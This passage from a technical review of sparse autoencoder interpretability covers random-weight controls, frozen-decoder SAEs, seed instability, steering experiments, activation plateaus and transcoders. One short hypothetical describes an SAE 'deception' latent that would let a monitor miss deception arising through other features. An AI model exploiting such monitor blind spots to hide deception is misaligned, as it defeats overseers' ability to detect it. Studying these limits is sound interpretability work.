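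$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not learned})}$$

If latents pass equally often with and without learning, the last fraction is 1 and a pass does not change the odds. The latents in the trained network may still be meaningful, but the score is not evidence that they are. Researchers have removed learning from the network by giving it random weights, and from the SAE by fixing part of it at random values.

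### How the interpretability score works

SAEs have too many latents to examine by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe and score them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a version in which Llama 3.1 70B first reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short explanation. Llama then takes a test called fuzzing, in which it sees only the explanation and a set of passages with some tokens marked by special characters. The latent fires on the marked tokens in, say, half of these passages, and Llama must tell which passages those are.

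The score is again an AUC, here the probability that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In a related test, detection, the language model only has to identify which passages contain a token that activates the latent.

Both tests compare a description with a record of where the latent fires. Neither uses the network's weights or output, so two networks whose latents fire on the same tokens get the same score, regardless of how each network uses those latents.

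### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | original | normal text |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random, with each matrix's original mean and variance | normal text |
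| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | same, but with the trained token embeddings and unembedding | normal text |
| Step 0 | as they were before training began | normal text |
| Noise control | original | a new random vector for every token |

The embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In the noise control, two occurrences of the same word get unrelated vectors, so the activations contain no information about the text.

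For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three versions with randomized weights overlapped across layers. The noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the text with noise, scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures followed a broadly similar pattern. The results were much the same in the two models where the researchers tried training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

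The random and trained models matched more closely at larger sizes. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The re-randomized models also resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the size of the weights, which re-randomizing preserves.

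Researchers often evaluate an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions worsen. This test is uninformative for a random network, which predicts very badly with or without the SAE. A random network can therefore serve as a control for descriptions of activations, but not for tests of how well the reconstruction preserves useful predictions.

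### One token or many

The latents looked different. One latent from layer 12 of the step-0 model fired on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaching, simulation equipment and running shoes. A latent from layer 12 of a re-randomized model fired on "small". Latents like these are easy to describe, and an SAE can find them in a random network because a token's embedding still influences the activations several layers later.

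To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fired most strongly and calculated the share $\pi(v)$ of its total activation that fell on each token type $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\ln \pi(v)$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across token types is 0 if the latent fires on a single type and about 2.3 if it divides its activation equally among ten. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so it distinguished trained models from random ones, which the fuzzing score could not do.

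High entropy alone is not evidence of learning, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and nobody could describe them. The latents that distinguished the trained model had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning they fired on many different tokens for a reason the language model could describe. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

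A latent that fires on a single token can still be a model feature, because a trained network may well need to represent the current token's identity, for example to copy a name. Entropy helps to show that training produced a latent's firing pattern, but it doesn't show that later layers use the latent.

### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for these results and do not decide between them. One is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

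$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so they are still sparse. An SAE may therefore recover features of the text from a layer that has learned nothing about them.

The other explanation is that random layers add sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the planted data than to reconstruct the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer ReLU network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests the network's output looked fairly sparse whatever the input. Sets of word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network.

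Under either explanation, some of the structure in activation vectors would be there without training. This weakens the argument that the structure is likely to be useful because training shaped the weights that produce the vectors.

Heap and colleagues cite a contrary result from Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess-playing transformers considerably better when the transformers were trained than when their weights were random. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse patterns in language tend to line up with concepts, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not appear as a sparse pattern in the record of a game. If they are right, a random network should come close to a trained one on concepts that can be read directly from the tokens, but not on concepts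 that a model must compute. Averaging over randomly chosen latents mixes these two kinds of concept.

### SAEs with frozen parts

The other kind of control keeps the trained network and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted SAEs on real activations:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
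- In the *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and only its threshold and its decoder direction learn.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. After every step, the training procedure moves any direction that has gone too far back to this limit.

The experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents per SAE, then judge from each description which of 100 passages activated the latent. Sparse probing picks the single latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a given property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well that latent classifies new texts.

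The causal editing test uses the RAVEL benchmark. Researchers use a trained mask to choose some of the latent values for "Paris", for example, and replace them with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues summarize the results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of this. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma, using the better random starting values for each baseline:

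| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on editing from the soft-frozen one. Across all the models, layers and SAE types, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. So training the whole SAE usually helps, though often by less than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the right directions.

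Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit with no effect would also score about 0.5 on editing, because it would leave every attribute alone. Relative to these starting points, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the fully trained SAE's improvement on probing but only a quarter of it on editing. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. The baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence about random directions, because the trained SAEs hardly edited anything successfully.

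Interpretability and probing tests depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn to respond to real patterns in the text while their output directions stay random. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two tests, and the frozen-encoder SAE did worse. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. Even so, some fixed random projections looked meaningful. In probing, the researcher also uses labelled examples to select the best of tens of thousands of latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary this large will contain some good matches by chance.

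### How random is a decoder held near its start?

The soft-frozen decoder gave the most striking results, matching full training on editing and nearly matching it on interpretability. This counts against SAEs only if the decoder's directions are still random.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that they cannot represent any particular feature of the model. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is at most about

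$$e^{-2304\,\times\,0.8^2/2} \approx 10^{-320}$$

With 73,728 latents, the chance that the feature lies within reach of any of them is still below $10^{-315}$.

This calculation is about matching a feature exactly, and an SAE can make use of much less. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{f}$ a feature at right angles to it, as nearly all directions are in so many dimensions. The constraint permits the latent to move to

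$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. By that standard, 0.6 is a strong match. The latent has a large random component, but training can choose the rest freely.

Several latents together can do better. If $k$ of them move towards the same feature from different random starts, their random parts largely cancel, and the sum has a cosine with the feature of about

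$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/k}}$$

For ten latents, this is 0.92. An SAE with 160 active latents could form such groups for some features, although nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs do.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The second column of this table gives the highest cosine a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to the latent's starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
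|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They emphasize that the probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But the last two rows suggest that much of the benefit of training the decoder comes from the small freedom the limit still allows. A minimum cosine of 0.95 leaves only a tenth of each direction's squared length free, yet this closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and 75% of the gap in editing. Probing does not follow this pattern, as expected of a test that depends mainly on the encoder.

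The results do support the narrower claim that a latent can pass these tests while pointing mostly in an arbitrary direction. This may also apply to ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, most decoder directions in an unrestricted JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starts, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suspect that SAEs lower their loss mainly by slightly adjusting random directions. Comparing the learned part of each soft-frozen direction with the latents of a fully trained SAE would help show whether those adjustments point towards the same features.

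### Changing the seed or the dictionary size

If an SAE's directions depend partly on its initial weights, changing those weights should produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. The SAEs in each pair differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights.

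They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared for SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight.

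Some of the unshared latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A second training run may therefore not find the same latent, even when that latent has a clear explanation.

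The amount of disagreement depends on the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared only the decoder directions of 96 TopK SAEs for a layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs; 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% in at most 5%. SAEs that penalize the sum of their coefficients had almost no latents that reappeared so rarely, but they explained less of the variance. After ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

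The unstable latents also affected GPT-2's predictions less. Deleting some stable latents from the reconstruction worsened the predictions considerably more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, even though the stable latents fired only about 2.4 times as often.

Unlike the interpretability score, stability distinguished the trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the random network, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while many latents still had high detection scores. But stability is still a test for features of the activations, not for features the network computes with. In the two-activation network near the start, SAEs with different seeds would keep finding $x_1$, which the network never uses. In the toy network with two pairs of features, SAEs repeatedly settled on the same wrong diagonals.

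Dictionary size is another arbitrary choice, as it was for the data on a circle. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a larger SAE may replace one latent with several more specific ones, and that a second SAE can be trained to split latents into more specific components. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with different random seeds agreed less when their dictionaries were larger.

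Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. In the 2025 version of their paper, they attribute the disagreement between seeds to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. This explanation leaves open whether the model has a definite list of features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from such a list, and most types of SAE still failed to recover it. Disagreement between seeds is therefore strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the model's own, but much weaker evidence that the model has no features of its own.

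### Testing latents against fake copies

A researcher who searches tens of thousands of latents for one related to sentiment will find many that seem related by chance. To address this, Enkhbayar (2025) used a statistical control called knockoffs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The method gives each latent a fake copy that has nearly the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the sentiment labels. A latent that is genuinely related to sentiment should predict it better than its copy does.

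Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from a layer of Pythia-70M and recorded their values on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He fitted one classifier to all 512 latents and their 512 copies, and compared the classifier's weights:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy. If the latent adds nothing to what the others reveal about sentiment, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all latents with $W_j \geq t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold for which

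$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \leq -t}{\text{number with } W_j \geq t} \leq 0.1$$

The method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have had equally large negative values, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, on average no more than about 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

Those assumptions are only approximately true here. The guarantee requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar modelled them as Gaussian, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Starting with the most active latents also leaves out rare ones.

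The larger problem is that a latent can fail the test and still be real. The method tests for sentiment, so it should reject a latent for dates or French text, however faithfully that latent reflects the model. It can also reject a real sentiment latent if another latent carries the same information. The 75% of latents it rejected therefore need not be the noise or spurious correlations that Enkhbayar describes. He also suggests that large negative values identify misleading latents, but the method relies on some of these values arising by chance.

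A latent that passes is associated with the labels people gave the sentences, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this need not make it causally important. The test doesn't use the model's output. A latent that fires on the word "terrible" could pass in a network with random weights, because the word predicts a bad review whether or not the network uses it. Replacing the labels with the model's own predictions would make the test reflect the network's behavior more closely, but it would still measure correlation. To find out whether the network uses the latent, a researcher has to change the latent's value and check whether the output changes.

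## Pushing activations along a direction and watching the output

Let $c_i$ be a latent's current value and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. To set the latent to a new value $v$ while the network runs, a researcher replaces the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - c_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and lets the later layers process $\mathbf{x}'$ as usual. Setting $v$ to zero is *ablation*, and setting it unusually high or low is *steering*. Steering also works without an SAE, because one can add a multiple of any direction to the activation vector.

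Intervention is the usual answer to the objection that latents only describe statistics. It correctly rules out variables that have no effect on the output, such as $x_1$ in the two-activation network near the start.

### What steering has shown

The best-known steering results come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

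Another latent fired on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. With the latent set to three times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message for correct code. With it set to minus five times its maximum, the model responded to faulty code with the result that correct code would have given. A third latent fired on functions that add numbers. Steering with it led the model to report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

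Templeton and colleagues interpreted these latents using only text that activated them, then steered with them on text that did not. The effects matched the interpretations, which would be surprising if the latents were unrelated to the model's computation. The researchers still acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured this computation faithfully.

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, also took steering as evidence that SAEs find more than clusters in the data. A known way to make GPT-2 XL write angry text is to add the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". They found that adding a single anger latent produced more angry words than adding the whole difference, for the same damage to the model's general predictions. That latent made up only 16% of the summed latent activations on the last token of "Anger".

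In their second case, they tried to steer the model towards weddings using only the latents that had a clear meaning on the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly". This worked much worse than the original steering vector. Subtracting a few latents taken from the contrasting sentence, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", helped a great deal. The first three of these seemed to concern the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why they mattered.

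*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a more recent replication, also found that steering works in selected cases but depends heavily on the settings. It used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The steering strength needed ranged from 2 for a coffee latent to 15 for one that fired on phrases such as "would have". Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect.

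A language model had labeled the latent in the paper's title "references to coffee", but the latent also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama produced "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result was therefore consistent with the latent's firing pattern but not with its label. A researcher who steered the latent only in sentences about drinks would probably have missed the mismatch.

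### Reading a variable and changing it

Even a specific, repeatable effect does not show that a direction is a model feature. Suppose a layer stores two features along directions that are not at right angles:

$$\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{f}_2 = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad \mathbf{x} = z_1\mathbf{f}_1 + z_2\mathbf{f}_2$$

The network has one output for each strength, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It can't read $z_1$ by taking the dot product with $\mathbf{f}_1$, because that gives $z_1 + 0.6z_2$. It has to use a direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{f}_2$:

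$$\mathbf{r}_1 = (1,\,-0.75), \qquad \mathbf{r}_1\cdot\mathbf{x} = z_1$$

Similarly, $\mathbf{r}_2 = (0,\,1.25)$ reads $z_2$. The table shows what happens to the outputs after a step of length 1 in three directions.

| Direction of the step | Change in output 1 | Change in output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{f}_1$, which stores feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mathbf{r}_1$, which reads feature 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
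| Midway between $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The best direction for reading feature 1 is 37 degrees from the best direction for changing it. A step along the reading direction changes output 1 more, but it also disturbs output 2. The midway direction is neither feature, yet a researcher who watched only output 1 would see steering along it succeed.

Ablating only feature 1 requires both $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_1$. If both features have strength 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). Removing its whole component along $\mathbf{f}_1$ leaves (0, 0.8), and output 1 falls to −0.6 instead of 0, because this also removes the part of feature 2 that lies along $\mathbf{f}_1$. We instead use $\mathbf{r}_1$ to find that feature 1 has strength 1, then subtract $1\,\mathbf{f}_1$.

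The same division applies to an SAE. A latent's label usually depends on its encoder, but steering uses only its decoder direction. In a companion to Conmy and Nanda's work, Lewis Smith kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a more thorough search for the best coefficients. At the same sparsity, the new reconstructions preserved more of the model's predictive performance than the original encoder's did. A random dictionary did very poorly even with this search, so the trained directions contributed to the result.

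But a decoder direction can have the expected effect even if it only partly overlaps with a feature. This may have happened in the causal-editing tests of SAEs whose decoders were kept close to random directions.

### Heimersheim's criterion

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, proposed a stricter standard in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*. He wants model features to be a property of the weights, so that researchers can recognize them without the full dataset. The toy models of superposition meet this standard, because their weights are visibly arranged around the feature directions.

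Heimersheim gives two hypothetical examples of latents that would fail. In one, a language model trains on a large collection of text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. He expects the SAE to find latents for things like Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style. The model would have no dedicated directions for these, because it never saw Wikipedia in training.

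In the other example, researchers train an SAE on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk. One latent appears to represent strategic deception, but the model uses other features, including one for power dynamics. The deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on this latent would miss deception that arises from the power-dynamics feature in other situations.

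Steering probably wouldn't show whether the model computes with either latent. If the Wikipedia latent is a mixture of the model's features for citations and formal prose, pushing activations along it should still make the text look more like Wikipedia. Pushing along the deception latent would also raise the power-dynamics feature if the two directions overlap.

Heimersheim therefore challenges others to tell five real SAE latents from five invented ones with similar properties. They may run the model on individual prompts but may not consult the dataset. He is concerned about latents that an SAE learns only because a concept is common in the data. He doesn't object to an SAE missing a concept that is absent from its training data. Training the SAE on exactly the model's training data would not remove his concern, since a model need not use every common concept. He accepts that researchers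 who treat latents only as convenient tools for describing and steering a model do not need to meet the challenge.

### Plateaus around real activations

Theories of computation in superposition suggest that interference could build up when a network computes with overlapping features over many layers. The network would then need some form of error correction that suppresses small changes in a feature's value but lets large ones through.

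For example, suppose that later layers ignore any change below 0.3. A step of length 1 along one feature's direction changes that feature by 1, so it gets through. A step of the same length spread equally over 100 perpendicular features changes each by only 0.1, so none of it does. This leads to two predictions:

- Real activation vectors should sit on *plateaus*, where small steps in arbitrary directions barely change the output.
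- Steps along feature directions should leave the plateau sooner than steps in other directions.

The same mechanism would make ordinary steering less informative, because a wrong direction could steer almost as cleanly as the right one. If a direction has a cosine of only 0.6 with a feature, a step of length 1.67 along it changes the feature by 1 and leaves a remainder of length 1.33. If that remainder is spread evenly over 100 other features, each changes by about 0.13, which is too little to affect the output.

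Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested both predictions on GPT-2 small. They changed the activation vector of the last token early in the model, often by rotating it by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length:

$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\mathbf{x} + \sin\theta\;\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$. They then calculated the KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed.

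Rotating real activation vectors barely changed the predictions until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, while rotating artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance changed them immediately. In the second experiment, steps from one real activation vector towards another changed the predictions sooner than steps towards an artificial vector. The difference between two real vectors was a rough substitute for a feature direction, because it should involve a few hundred features instead of all of them.

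The comparison is fair only if the artificial vectors match the covariance of the real activations. If 2 of a layer's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, as in the GPT-2 example above, a direction drawn uniformly at random has on average only 0.3% of its squared length in those two dimensions. A vector drawn with the right covariance has about 90% of its squared distance from the mean there. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to the uniformly drawn directions, so almost anything derived from real activations would have looked special in comparison.

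Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on any activation vector it would not normally produce. Some evidence suggests that the plateaus are learned. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that stable regions emerge during training and become sharper with more training or in larger models.

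### A flaw in the comparison of directions

The result about sensitive directions did not hold up as well. A step from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ towards another vector $\mathbf{t}$ follows $\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{x}$, so it subtracts some of the original activation as well as adding some of $\mathbf{t}$. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced these directions with differences between two vectors, both unrelated to the original, and tested them at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens.

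Directions computed by subtracting the original activation had a larger effect than those computed without it, whether the other vectors were real or artificial. Without the subtraction, real and artificial differences had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post that this might largely explain his result.

The correction applies most directly to steps in a straight line, the only kind Lee and Heimersheim used. In a rotation, only the part of $\mathbf{t} - \mathbf{x}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$ matters, and subtracting $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{t}$ doesn't change that part. Some of the earlier evidence came from rotations, so the flaw may not account for all of it. The plateaus also remain after the correction.

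The new baseline also changed the results for SAEs. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than an evenly drawn random step of the same length. Covariance-matched steps usually did about as much damage as the reconstruction, though this varied by layer. Individual latents always had a larger effect than evenly drawn directions, but only some SAEs had latents with a larger effect than covariance-matched ones. SAEs with a lower L0 did better. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations had no clear advantage.

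*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activation vectors by combining SAE latents, and these also lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Copying the statistical and geometric relationships among real latents made the vectors more realistic but did not reproduce the plateaus. This may be because the SAE dictionary is wrong, or because the artificial combinations break rules that real ones follow, even if the dictionary is right.

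### Where the plateaus come from

Later work traced the plateaus to particular parts of the network. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activations from one prompt's vector to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then switched abruptly to that of the second. Other pairs had no plateaus, and the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

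Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Freezing the outputs of the feedforward layers eliminated the plateaus, whereas freezing attention made little difference. The size of the feedforward layers' Jacobians also peaked at the boundary. These results explain how plateaus form, but many nonlinear layers in a row could produce them by separating whole inputs from each other, without correcting errors in individual features.

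### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a more specific test. If the network treats two directions as features, a step along either one should leave the plateau sooner than a step along a mixture of the two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the components of a step along the two directions at the point where it leaves the plateau, each divided by the value needed when stepping along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the curve

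$$a^p + b^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the network has no preference for the two directions over their mixtures. A response of this kind also can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions, which superposition would require. If $p$ is larger, mixtures have to go further. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture must be longer than a pure step by a factor of

$$2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

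The researchers perturbed an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response near the end of the model. The contrastive directions in the table are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on a later layer. The random differences are averages over unmatched prompts, so they have realistic covariance but no shared concept.

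| Type of direction | Average $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Top principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result also held in five other language models. The principal components are especially relevant to the main question because these high-variance directions were no more privileged than random ones. The SAE latents did better, but the researchers tested only the 33 most active, which may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

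The preference is small. The median $p$ for contrastive directions was 2.3, which means an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a pure step. It would have to be 41% longer if each direction had a fully independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their candidates are imperfect copies of the true features, which would lower $p$. When they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8.

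Unlike a simple steering demonstration, this test gives a lower score to a near miss. In preliminary experiments, however, searching for directions with the highest $p$ turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. The researchers conclude that a value above 2 is probably necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. The test itself needs no labelled data, but it separates groups of directions, whereas Heimersheim's challenge requires judging each latent.

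### Steering between basins

The most recent work is on regions of activation space instead of single directions. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved along a circle through two activation vectors and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Between two real vectors, they usually found a barrier where the output changed quickly, with a basin on each side where it changed more slowly. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996.

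This result is more favorable to methods that study where activations concentrate. Directional density also uses a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as its baseline, so the layers respond to structure in real activations that this baseline lacks. However, the basins are regions, and their existence does not show which directions within them the model uses.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering works by moving an activation vector from one basin to another. Moving the activation of only the first response token into a refusal basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

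They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between its average activations on the two languages. They chose the strength for each token that would place its activation at the calmest point of the neighbouring basin, rather than using the same strength everywhere. On web text not used for tuning, this raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%, compared with 82.4% for the best possible choice of strength at each token. The gain suggests that the basins affect how far to push. All three methods pushed in the same direction, so the comparison doesn't test whether that direction is a model feature.

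## Transcoders that match the output by another mechanism

Steering and ablation show that a direction affects the output, but not which steps connect the two. Those steps are hard to trace with SAEs, which describe the activation vectors before and after a feedforward layer. The neurons in between apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one latent on a later one changes with the input.

In 2024, researchers began to use *transcoders* instead. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that receives a layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts its output $\mathbf{y}$:

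$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Training uses the same kind of loss as for an SAE, with $\mathbf{y}$ as the target. The transcoder then replaces the layer. Its latents contain the nonlinearity, so each makes an additive contribution to the latents of later layers.

A transcoder learns a layer's function, which should tie its latents more closely to the layer's mechanism than those of an SAE, which learns only the outputs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a small language model whose feedforward layers keep only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons for each token. A layer's output is therefore an exact sparse sum of known directions, as SAEs assume. They trained an SAE and a transcoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The average cosine between a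 true direction and the nearest decoder direction was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder also did better under other sparsity settings, where it no longer had the same form as the layer. Still, although the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only 1%, a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

### From describing to replacing

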